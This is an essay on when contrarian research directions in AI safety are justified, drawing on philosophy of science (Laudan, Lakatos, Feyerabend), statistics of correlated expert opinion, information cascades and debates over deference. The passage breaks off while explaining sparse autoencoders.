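# When Is a Contrarian Research Direction in AI Safety Warranted?

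## What a contrarian research direction is, and why working on an idea differs from believing it

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to act as its developers and users intend. Researchers disagree a good deal about method, and some reject the work that occupies most of their colleagues and propose something else. Judging whether they have good grounds requires definitions, because "contrarianism" can mean several kinds of dissent.

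An established approach is a line of research that has a large share of a field's people, money and papers. AI safety has several. In training on feedback, people or other AI models rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like those rated highly. Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Red-teamers attack a model to find inputs that make it misbehave, while evaluators measure what it can do and how it behaves in tests. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided, usually with help from other AI systems.

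A contrarian research direction is a line of research whose case depends on the claim that the established approach is mistaken, insufficient or overstaffed. The case for working on a neglected topic doesn't need that claim. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found only one paper mainly about biological risk among 2,182 AI safety papers. A biologist can choose that subject because so few people work on it, without criticizing interpretability research. If the same biologist argues that half of all interpretability researchers should retrain, the case becomes contrarian because it depends on the claim that interpretability is overstaffed.

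A dissenting belief does not by itself give a researcher a contrarian research direction. A researcher may think that training on feedback will fail for more capable systems, say so publicly, and still work on it because they have nothing better to work on. Someone can also think an approach works well and still want people to leave it. The philosopher Thomas Nickles gives the example of David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, which ended a research programme by solving a long-standing mathematical problem, so people could move on without doubting his results.

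Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues from cases in astronomy, geology and biology that scientists who seem to disagree about which theory is currently better are often disagreeing about which one deserves further work. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, takes up Lichtenstein's reading of Copernicus, who had no finished system to set against Ptolemy's. On this reading, Copernicus judged that further revision was unlikely to make the Ptolemaic systems both simpler and more accurate, and that a deeper change of concepts might do better. A contrarian in AI safety usually makes the same two forecasts, one about the established approach and one about the alternative, and evidence that the established approach is unlikely to improve is not evidence that the alternative will do better.

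### How concentrated the published work is

Silva and Oduro had a language model sort 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They wanted to know how far safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and found no safety paper whose abstract mentions such harm. Their counts also help show which research directions are established. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Over the six years, interpretability made up 34.9% of them, red-teaming 19.3%, and alignment training, the category closest to training on feedback, 18.2%, for a combined 72%. Scalable oversight had 113 papers, about 5%, which would hardly make it established by paper count alone.

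Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents and their goals, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Its share fell because the rest of the field grew, while its own output went from about six papers to about eight.

Conference papers are a rough measure of effort, though. The count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints, industry reports, and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a lot of evaluation work probably appears. It includes only eleven papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities, but AI companies' published safety frameworks focus on those capabilities, so the companies presumably run such evaluations and report them elsewhere.

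The figures also depend on how the papers were sorted. Silva and Oduro counted general research on how models represent or reason as safety work even when it used toy models, which probably inflates the figure for interpretability. Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified many of the same papers under a wider definition. Of the 1,882 shared papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety work, Silva and Oduro gave only 27.3% that label. A count of papers also leaves out salaries, computing budgets and the people inside companies who never publish.

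The concentration is probably real at conferences, but 72% of the papers may not represent 72% of the work. Papers on the same subject can also pursue different ideas. Interpretability, for example, contains rival programmes, so a researcher can be a contrarian within it.

### The problem of innovation

A researcher who proposes a contrarian direction will soon be asked for results. Reasonable as that sounds, a new idea has no results yet, because someone has to work on an idea before it produces any. A field that insisted on results first would therefore block every new idea, including the good ones.

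Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher known for attacking fixed rules of scientific method, complained that demanding a guarantee of performance is "putting the cart before the horse", because only the research itself could supply the guarantee. He wrote this in *More clothes from the emperor's bargain basement* (1981), a review of a book by Larry Laudan. Philosophers now call the difficulty the problem of innovation, and Rachel Laudan and Larry Laudan stated it more sharply in *Dominance and the disunity of method* (1989). If scientists should demand strong support before accepting a theory, how can it ever be rational for them to use new theories, which have nearly always been tested less than the old ones? An older school, following Hans Reichenbach, considered the development of new theories outside rational assessment and left it to historians and psychologists, which doesn't help a funder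 choose between two proposals.

Larry Laudan had in fact offered an answer in the very book under review, *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Laudan separated two decisions. Acceptance means treating a theory or method as true or reliable enough to rely on. Pursuit means working on an idea to develop and test it, without necessarily believing it. Scientists often pursue theories that are, in Laudan's words, "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals", and they contradict themselves only if the two decisions share one standard. (Laudan also proposed a rule for pursuit, based on how fast an approach solves problems, but the distinction stands without it.)

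Acceptance is itself weaker than belief. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, a reply to critics, Laudan (1981) wrote that scientists often accept theories long before the evidence warrants believing them true. Similarly, in engineering, a company that relies on a monitoring method when it releases a model has accepted the method, whether or not its staff believe it works.

The distinction between working on an idea and believing it helps resolve a common dispute in AI safety. If someone wants to use an untested method to certify a system for release, it is fair to ask for strong evidence that the method is reliable. But if someone wants two years and three colleagues to find out whether the method can work at all, the same demand is open to Feyerabend's complaint. Contrarians make the opposite mistake when they argue successfully that an idea is worth trying and then talk as if they had shown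 that it works.

When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, much of the research at the time favoured stomach acid. It was too early to accept their theory, but it was well worth investigating. Marshall and Warren turned out to be right, as did Copernicus and most of the other dissenters philosophers like to cite. Because these examples are mostly successes, they make pursuing a contrarian idea look safer than it is.

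This also doesn't mean that every idea deserves a turn. Jamie Shaw, extending Feyerabend's worry, argues that when research has no deadline, we might as well treat all proposals as equally promising. Shaw cites studies comparing reviewers' scores with later success, which found that the scores have some predictive value for less than five years but not over the long term. Shaw exempts research that has a timetable for practical or moral reasons, such as vaccine research in a pandemic. Fischer doubts this division and replies that basic research has deadlines too, since a community that stops building experiments loses the people who know how to run them. Neither view gives much support to a contrarian in AI safety. Most people in the field think its problems are urgent, which puts it in Shaw's exempt class, and if Fischer is right, Shaw's argument doesn't hold for basic research either.

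### Why work on an idea that is probably false

Pursuitworthiness is the degree to which an idea merits research effort, given its expected gains, its costs and the alternatives. Fischer, following Charles Sanders Peirce's "economy of research", writes it as a subtraction:

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

Here R is a research project, C is its cost, and EEG is its expected epistemic gain. EEG is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of what researchers would learn from each outcome multiplied by its probability. The probability that the idea is true is only one of several factors in this sum, so a project with a small chance of a very large gain can have a higher EEG than one that would probably yield a small gain.

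Some invented numbers show how this goes, and where it stops working.

| Project | Chance of success | Gain if it succeeds | Gain if it fails | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step in an established approach | 90% | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| Long shot with a clear test | 10% | 100 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Long shot with no clear test | 10% | 100 | 0 | 8 | 2.0 |

A researcher who gives the long shot a 10% chance thinks it is probably false, but working on it is still the best choice if failure would teach something. Without a clear test, failure would teach nothing, and the safe project is the better choice. The ranking is also sensitive to the estimated chance of success. If the chance is really 5%, the long shot with a clear test drops to 1.75, and a contrarian who honestly estimated 10% has picked the wrong project.

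Nobody has such numbers for real research. Fischer acknowledges that gains and costs come in different units, and that in foundational work nobody can list all the outcomes. The comparison still works in easy cases, such as choosing between two projects with equal prospects and unequal costs. It also explains why a project should be informative even if it fails. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, cite the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or ruled it out. Few alignment proposals offer a test that would be so informative either way.

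Duerr and Fischer borrow from the philosopher Peter Achinstein a list of what pursuing a hypothesis involves: stating it precisely, relating it to other hypotheses, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them. A scientist can do all of this without believing the hypothesis, or even thinking it probable. Scientists also study models they know to be false. Thomas Schelling's model of social segregation grossly distorts real cities, yet researchers widely regard it as worth exploring. Laudan went further and allowed that one scientist may alternate between two traditions that contradict each other.

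### What a field should pursue and what one person should pursue

"Someone should work on this" and "I should work on this" are separate claims, but people arguing about contrarian research often conflate them. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer (2012), in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, separate them by defining an inquiry X as worth pursuing for Y exactly when working on it serves some set of goals Z. If Y is a whole research community, the question is whether the idea would serve the field. If Y is one person, the answer also depends on that person's training, equipment, salary and career. For example, a philosopher can think climate measurement is extremely important and still be the wrong person to attempt it.

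Thomas Kuhn worried that if scientists shared a single standard of choice, they would all make the same decision at the same time and nobody would try anything new. On that view, a field needs disagreement to stay diverse. Laudan and Laudan argued, using an example from geophysics, that a rational community whose members hold differing standards can encourage innovation and still eventually reach consensus. Šešelja and colleagues give Kuhn a simpler answer, which is that a community can agree that several ideas merit work and then divide them up. This seems right, and it makes disputes over research directions much less heated. An interpretability researcher can say that agent foundations deserves a dozen good people without joining them or conceding that interpretability is failing.

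A community also has to choose a combination of projects. In one of their examples, a funder thinks one theory is more promising than another, but funding it would use the whole budget. The second theory and another strong candidate would together cost less. The funder may do better to fund those two, even though the first theory is more promising than the second. So the field can be right to decline a contrarian's idea even when it is better than something the field is funding.

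### Motive and merit

Attention-seeking means choosing or presenting a position for the notice it brings, so that the choice would change if the notice disappeared. People often accuse contrarians of this, sometimes correctly, and then wrongly treat the accusation as a refutation. Fischer discusses a parable by the philosopher Will Fleisher that shows the mistake. Sammy, a scientist who works better after a sandwich, must choose between two labs with equally viable theories and picks the one near a sandwich shop. Fischer notes that closing the food shops would change where Sammy wants to work but would not make that lab's theory any less interesting.

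A researcher who works on an idea only for the attention would leave if the attention stopped, but the idea would be as good or as bad as before. Neither vanity nor sincerity in a researcher shows whether the idea is good. Šešelja and colleagues make the same distinction in the case of Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in the 1910s. Knowing what personally motivated Wegener doesn't settle whether the reasons he gave should have interested geologists.

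Motive matters again when outsiders cannot check the work. A funder weighing a long shot needs to know its chance of success, its cost and what has already failed, and for a young research programme the main source for this is often the person proposing it. If that person would drop the idea as soon as the audience left, their estimates probably lean towards whatever holds an audience. Their motive is then evidence about how reliable they are, and it bears on the idea only as far as the funder has to take their word. The funder doesn't have to take their word for a proof that a computer can check, but has to rely on it heavily for a ten-year theoretical programme whose progress only a handful of people can follow.

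Researchers in established approaches, like dissenters, can have a personal interest in defending their work. Remco Heesen, whom Fischer cites, has pointed out that science rewards researchers for producing more results at the expense of making sure that any given result is reproducible, and those rewards apply to established approaches too. Someone who chose interpretability because the jobs are there has a motive as unrelated to merit as Sammy's. A funder who discounts a contrarian's testimony for self-interest should also discount the majority's, to the extent that their jobs and citations depend on staying in their current approach.

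## When a field's agreement counts as evidence against a dissenter

A contrarian has to explain why so many colleagues disagree. If ninety out of a hundred researchers think a method works, a dissenter is probably wrong, but how likely that is depends on whether the ninety examined the evidence separately. If one of them examined it and the rest took that person's word, the evidence has been checked once rather than ninety times.

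Most real cases lie somewhere in between, and a standard result in statistics puts numbers on them. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a monitoring method catches a model that is lying. Each estimate contains a random error of the same typical size. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so an average of ten estimates is about three times as accurate as a single one, and an average of a hundred is ten times as accurate. Shared errors don't cancel. If the errors of any two people have correlation r (0 when unrelated, 1 when identical), the variance of the average rises from σ²/n to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, where σ² is the variance of one person's estimate. The group is then only as accurate as a smaller number of independent people:

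effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, 100 researchers count as about five independent ones, because 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8.

| Correlation r | 10 researchers | 100 researchers | 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However large the group, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, so a field can grow tenfold without its consensus becoming noticeably better evidence.

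Agreement alone doesn't reveal r, because r measures shared error. Chemists agree that water contains hydrogen because they are right, so their agreement shouldn't be counted as a single opinion. To discount a consensus, a dissenter has to point to something that would have made people agree even if they had been wrong, such as a shared dataset or employer.

The discount for correlated errors also has a limit. Suppose the dissenter is as skilled as each colleague and makes errors unrelated to theirs. This assumption is generous, since they have probably read the same papers. The most accurate weighted average then gives the dissenter about 1% of the weight against a hundred independent colleagues. If the colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the dissenter's weight rises to about 17%, which still leaves 83% for the field.

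### How sensible people stop adding evidence

People can copy each other without being lazy or timid. In an information cascade, earlier choices are such strong evidence that a person does best to follow them, whatever their own evidence shows. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has one private piece of evidence and sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

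Ann follows her own evidence. If she adopts and Bob's evidence is also favourable, he adopts too. If his is unfavourable, the two pieces cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. Carol can infer that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Together these outweigh any unfavourable evidence of her own, so she adopts regardless. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from Carol's choice and is in the same position she was. Everyone afterwards also adopts, without adding to the public evidence from Ann's and Bob's choices.

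If each private piece of evidence is right 70% of the time, these rules lead to the wrong cascade about 25% of the time, which is hardly better than the 30% error rate of one person acting alone. A majority vote among 101 people who each followed their own evidence would be wrong less than one time in ten thousand. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) includes a theorem that people who learn from each other's choices in this general way reach a cascade in finite time with probability 1. It also gives the example of people taking umbrellas because others have, when the first person may never have checked the forecast.

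The model fits poorly when the question is whether a published result is correct, because scientists usually publish their reasons and anyone who doubts the result can read them. The model fits better when people choose a research topic. A student can see that several hundred people have gone into interpretability, but not how many of them had a good reason.

### The dispute over deference

Gregory Lewis argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people should nearly always defer to expert opinion about what is true. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges and have discussed all the same evidence, but Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice gives 40%. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, should say 60%, because favouring either judge would make his errors larger over many such disputes. Adam and Beatrice know as much about their own reliability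 as Oliver does, so they should say 60% too. Adam can't justify staying at 80% by pointing to the leaf shapes he finds convincing, because he already used them to reach that figure and would be counting them twice. Where one side knows far more than the other, Lewis thinks the less informed side should move almost all the way to the better informed side's view.

Lewis asks critics who say the experts are biased, "How are you better?" Showing that economists forecast badly doesn't help an amateur who forecasts no better. If ideology distorts economists' views, it probably distorts the amateur's as well. Even if a bias affects only the experts, they may still be more reliable than the critic because they know so much more. If they aren't, some other group of informed people may be.

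Most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as Lewis's, so a consistent deferrer should apparently defer to them and stop deferring. Lewis admits to having no tidy answer and exempts the rule of deference from itself. Deference also weakens the evidence it relies on. Suppose Adam, Beatrice and Charlie privately think 80%, 40% and 40%, which average 53%. If Beatrice moves to 60% out of respect for Adam and reports that figure, the average becomes 60%, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times. A commenter on the essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight in sequence, each person mixing their own observation with the average so far. More deference made the crowd slower to reach the right answer, even though it improved individual guesses until the average made up about 78% of each guess.

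Lewis's remedy is for people to keep two estimates, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also takes everyone else's opinions into account. People should usually publish the first and act on the second. Surveys of AI safety researchers could easily ask for both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, gives people more licence to disagree. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) describes institutions where competent people produce bad results because their incentives reward something else and no one can do better by changing course alone. In such cases, he argues, an outsider may reasonably trust their own judgement over the institution's. In his main example, he sides with the economist Scott Sumner against the Bank of Japan on monetary policy.

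In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky separates picking a side in an existing dispute between experts, which an amateur can often do, from improving on what anyone knows, which takes years. He says most people should expect to do that between zero and two times in their lives. Contrarian research directions usually aim at an original contribution, so by his standard we should expect most of them to fail.

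One objection is that anyone can tell a story about bad incentives. Critics of interpretability can say that AI companies fund it because it looks good, and critics of agent foundations can say that its donors like grand theories. Yudkowsky replies that such stories have consequences one can check. For example, if infants died in American hospitals because parents didn't really care about them, as a cynic might suppose, few parents would go to great lengths to save their babies. But some drove for hours every month to buy a treatment that sellers could not legally ship to their state. Yudkowsky also recommends betting, and once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90% of its possible masses. Yudkowsky lost and came away trusting physicists more.

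This answers the objection when a question can be tested fairly soon, such as whether a lie detector works on a model that researchers have trained to lie. Whether it will work on systems far more capable than people can't be tested soon, so an explanation that appeals to bad incentives can go untested for years, and so can the field's own confidence.

Lewis reduces Yudkowsky's position to two claims, that expert groups are often wrong enough for a sensible outsider to beat them, and that outsiders can reliably tell when. Most of the disagreement is about the second. Lewis considers the evidence for it in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) thin, since the book's view on Japan came from a recognised economist and another success was a medical treatment tried on one person. Lewis credits Yudkowsky's circle with one major success, on AI, but says people known for successful dissent are right more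 often than chance and still wrong more often than right. The blog Bayesian Investor, in its review of the book, adds that anyone who claims to detect such expert failures should have decent evidence of being above average.

Lewis has the stronger argument about what to believe. Yudkowsky's method still has a narrower use, because an incentive that many experts share is likely to lead them to make the same errors, and Lewis agrees that opinions with a common origin deserve less weight. Finding such an incentive is a reason to raise one's estimate of r, but it doesn't show which way the experts are wrong.

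The economist Robin Hanson asks contrarians for evidence that outsiders can use. *Contrarian Excuses* says that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, and lists the excuses contrarians give instead of admitting this. They say that people laughed at Galileo, that experts have biases, that their critics have written less than they have, or that few people who have studied their arguments disagree. The last excuse deserves particular suspicion in a young field, because most people who spend years studying an approach probably found it promising before they started. This applies to interpretability as much as to any fringe programme.

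Hanson wants "strong outside indicators", signs that tend to go with contrarians being right and that a neutral person can see without mastering the details. A record of scored predictions would be one. Lewis suggests another, which is whether experts change their views after the supposedly decisive argument is published. If their views barely change, the argument was probably weaker than it looked.

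Lewis and Hanson both allow that a dissenting view may deserve investigation even if it is probably wrong. Laudan similarly distinguishes pursuing a view from accepting it. A field's agreement is therefore good evidence against relying on an alternative method, but much weaker evidence against letting a few people try it.

### What AI safety researchers have in common

There seems to be no published estimate of r for AI safety researchers, but there is a good deal of evidence that they share funders, training and places to publish. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Transformer is an AI news outlet whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving.) A small circle of donors with similar outlooks also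 pays for much of the training, including MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Many researchers publish first on the forum LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where even professional alignment researchers have to earn the trust of people already there to become members.

Companies that employ researchers may bias what everyone else gets to read. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, mostly out of concern for how the papers would look, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. If several companies hold back unflattering results, outside researchers who reason independently can still make the same mistake because they are all missing the same papers.

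In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied four places where the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company because of arguments there, and in the evenings reads safety papers posted on the same forums. They conclude that people from effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) and the study of existential risk have become one community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other.

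A qualitative account like this can show how an error might spread, but not how often it does. The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had given heavily to these causes in 2022, was a small natural experiment. Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving afterward, so the beliefs evidently didn't depend on that one donor, although other donors with much the same beliefs remained.

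Separation is easier to measure in co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as bias. For safety researchers the figure was 73.5%. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. But specialists tend to write papers with other specialists, and the study measured distance from AI ethics, so safety researchers could still disagree fiercely among themselves.

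Independent checking of results seems rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none of which cited a replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. The sample is very small and Navaie classified the papers alone, but the 95% confidence interval still puts the share of papers citing such a check below about 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations, so a contrarian who says a method has serious limits may be contradicting fewer people than they think.

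All this makes r = 0 very hard to believe, but r probably varies a lot from question to question. It should be highest for the ideas that bring people into the field, such as the belief that AI could soon become extremely dangerous, because people who reject those ideas seldom join. Critics of research on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) have this worry. Transformer reports that they point to a small group of overlapping authors who already expected such behaviour, and compare the field to research from fifty years ago that overestimated apes' grasp of language. But people supported by the same donors and forums disagree openly about which method works best. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, "misguided", and blames Anthropic's leaders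 and grantmakers who share their views.

The discount also applies to contrarians from inside the community. Someone who learned about AI risk on LessWrong and now rejects interpretability may have reached that view independently, but their opinion about AI risk is hardly independent.

### What independent agreement would look like

The simplest test is to ask people separately before they confer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) illustrates how a consensus usually forms instead. Its organisers drew up a draft from existing reports, sent it to a fourteen-member steering committee and all conference participants, and revised it over several rounds of comments. The participants came from universities, AI developers, governments and civil society, so their agreement is less likely to be explained by a shared employer or donor. But they all commented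 on the same draft, and may have accepted priorities that they would not each have named unprompted. A poll taken before the draft went out would have shown which priorities people named independently.

Researchers could also estimate r directly. Before an experiment, such as a test of a new lie detector on an unfamiliar model, a few dozen of them would each write down the result they expect. After enough experiments, they could calculate how strongly their errors correlate, and whether people with the same funder or the same training err in the same direction. The estimate would apply only to questions of that kind, but it would be more useful than arguing about groupthink in general.

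Whom a funder asks can matter more than how many people they ask. Suppose a hundred researchers form five groups of twenty, each with its own funders and training, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a group and 0.05 between groups. All hundred opinions together are worth about 6.9 independent opinions, while five opinions, one from each group, are worth about 4.2. With these invented numbers, a funder who asks those five people gets about 60% as much independent evidence as one who asks all hundred.

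Agreement is also more convincing when it comes from people who would have preferred another answer. If academic language researchers who resent the fashion for interpretability agree that one of its tools works, their agreement is hard to attribute to a common funder. The same is true of sceptics who change their minds after studying a method, and of employees who keep their opinion of it after moving to a rival company. A replication by a team using different methods would count for more than another endorsement.

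### Agreement about what to work on

People choose research topics for many reasons besides thinking them the most promising, so interpretability's large share of conference papers does not by itself show confidence in it. In a 2024 paper quoted in Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, explained why some academics had taken up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

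A topic can also stay small even though many researchers consider it important. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about studies with human participants, such as experiments on whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. The researchers broadly agreed that such studies provide valuable evidence, yet the studies remain rare in the field. The biggest obstacles were time, money and access to participants, and many respondents also reported friction with mentors or institutions. Technical researchers tended to value the work less. Most of the sample came through one interdisciplinary conference, so the field as a whole may be less enthusiastic.

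So the number of people working on something should carry little weight in an argument about whether that number is too high. A contrarian who says that a tool gives false readings is disputing a matter of fact, and has to answer Lewis's question about whether they are better placed to judge than the people who use it. If the contrarian says instead that too many people work on the tool, replying that hundreds of researchers have chosen to do so only repeats the complaint. Whether the number is too high depends on how much one more researcher would add there compared with elsewhere. In *Prefer Contrarian Questions*, Hanson recommends dissenting by asking unusual questions instead of giving unusual answers, which lets a researcher work on something different without claiming to know better than everyone else.

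People's choices of topic do provide some evidence about an approach when they have tried it themselves. A researcher who gives up an approach after three years, and explains why, has evidence that a newcomer attracted by the jobs lacks. Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. DeepMind has direct experience of the method, so its decision is more informative to outsiders than another hundred applications to a training programme would be, although companies also drop projects to save money.

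## How to tell whether an established approach has stalled

An established approach has stalled when, over a sustained period, it solves fewer of the problems that matter to its own goal for the effort spent. A team cutting back on a method after years of work doesn't prove this, because the team may just have lost patience. A contrarian who calls an approach exhausted has to choose a period, measure the effort and decide which problems matter, and any of these choices can reverse the conclusion.

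### Counting solved problems

Larry Laudan used different standards for accepting a theory and for pursuing it. He thought scientists should accept the research tradition (a family of theories with shared assumptions and methods) that has solved the most problems. But he thought it was always rational to pursue a tradition that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it has solved fewer in total.

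Laudan's example is John Dalton's atomic theory. In the early nineteenth century, the leading theory of chemical reactions was elective affinities, which held that each element bonds more readily with some elements than with others. It had a century of support and explained many reactions, while Dalton's theory faced serious problems. But Dalton predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios and in multiples of those ratios. Chemists could immediately use this to calculate the relative weights of atoms, and a lively line of research followed. By Laudan's standards, a chemist could have continued to accept the affinity theory while working only on Dalton's.

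Fischer thinks the rule makes some sense. A fast-moving field usually produces new questions, so a newcomer can hope to find easy ones. If little has happened in a field for years, other people have probably already answered the easy ones.

The speed of progress is hard to measure. Suppose 20 researchers using an established approach solved nine problems a year in its first four years, 40 solved five a year in the next four, and 80 solved two a year in the last two. An alternative approach is only four years old, and its five researchers have solved three problems a year.

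| Measure | Established approach | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Total problems solved | 60 | 12 |
| Problems per year, whole history | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Problems per year, last four years | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Problems per year, last two years | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Problems per researcher-year, whole history | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Problems per researcher-year, last two years | 0.025 | 0.60 |

By Laudan's measure, problems per year, the established approach does better over its whole history and over the last four years, but worse over the last two. Laudan never said how long the period should be. Fischer illustrates the difficulty with particle physics, where more than a decade of searching since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 has found no new particles. The programme looks stuck if we judge it on that decade, but it looks like one of the great successes of science if we include the twentieth century.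 The recent record may also be a poor guide to the future, because a new collider would reach energies that nobody has been able to probe.

The number of problems per year also doesn't account for how many people are doing the work. As Fischer points out, a line of research may make no progress only because everyone is working on something else. Dividing by researcher-years corrects for this, and in the example the alternative then does better over every period. The established approach also slows much more sharply by this measure, from 0.45 problems per researcher-year in its first four years to 0.125 in the next four and 0.025 in the last two.

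The alternative now solves 24 times as many problems per researcher-year as the established approach, but most of that advantage could come from having easy problems left. At the same age, the established approach solved 0.45 problems per researcher-year, compared with the alternative's 0.60. The figures are good evidence that the established approach has slowed down, but weak evidence that the alternative will do any better once it is ten years old.

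The comparison also depends on what counts as one problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* notes that explaining the motions of the planets could count as one problem or eight. In the invented case, a defender of the established approach might say that the alternative's three solutions each year are variations on a single result. The alternative would then solve one problem a year, and the established approach would win even over the last two years. The contrarian might answer that the established approach's four recent solutions only cleared up difficulties it had created, and count them as zero. Both could be sincere, since people tend to learn what counts as a problem from the tradition they trained in.

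Laudan's rule is more useful for judging an approach with a history than for judging a new one, as long as whoever applies it states the period, the effort and the list of problems. It doesn't solve the problem of innovation, because a new idea has no rate of progress yet.

### Progress on the wrong problems

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos cared about what kind of problems scientists were solving. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions they are willing to change. When a prediction fails, they change the assumptions and keep the core. This can be reasonable. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one.

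Lakatos called a research programme progressive if each new version predicts something that neither the earlier versions nor its rivals did, and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict when and where a comet would return, and it returned as he predicted. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society and explained afterwards why it had happened in Russia instead.

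Much alignment research aims to build a method and predicts few facts about the world, so this test doesn't fit it very well. Another of Lakatos's ideas, the degenerating problem-shift, fits better. He applied it to the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories. This raised smaller problems, which raised smaller ones still, and enough of them had solutions to keep everyone busy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Carnap ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos didn't object to changing the subject, provided the new problem was more interesting than the old one. In the worst case, though, researchers solve only problems that they created while working on the original one.

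Lakatos never said how badly a programme must degenerate before people should leave it, and he insisted that a degenerating programme can recover. Copernicanism shows the risk of leaving too early. If the earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift position over the year, but astronomers didn't measure that shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus's book. Few people in AI safety think they have that long, so the field will have to drop some approaches that might have recovered with more time.

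### What sparse autoencoders were for

Interpretability researchers recently asked whether their own approach, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), had stalled, and they published the answer. SAEs are a tool for finding the concepts that a language model uses.

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Reading them one at a time doesn't get far, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers suspect that this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept would have its own direction in the space of activations, with only a few concepts active at any moment. If so, a list of activations x is roughly a sum

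x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is the direction for one concept, each z is how strongly that concept is active, and nearly all the z's are zero.

An SAE is a small neural network that tries to find these directions. One half turns x into a much longer list of z's, often 16 to 64 times as long, and the other half uses the z's to rebuild x. In the standard version, training minimises

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the z's)

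so the SAE has to rebuild x accurately while using as few z's as possible, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers call each z a latent. To label one, they look at the text that activates it most and describe what that text has in common, such as mentions of living rooms.

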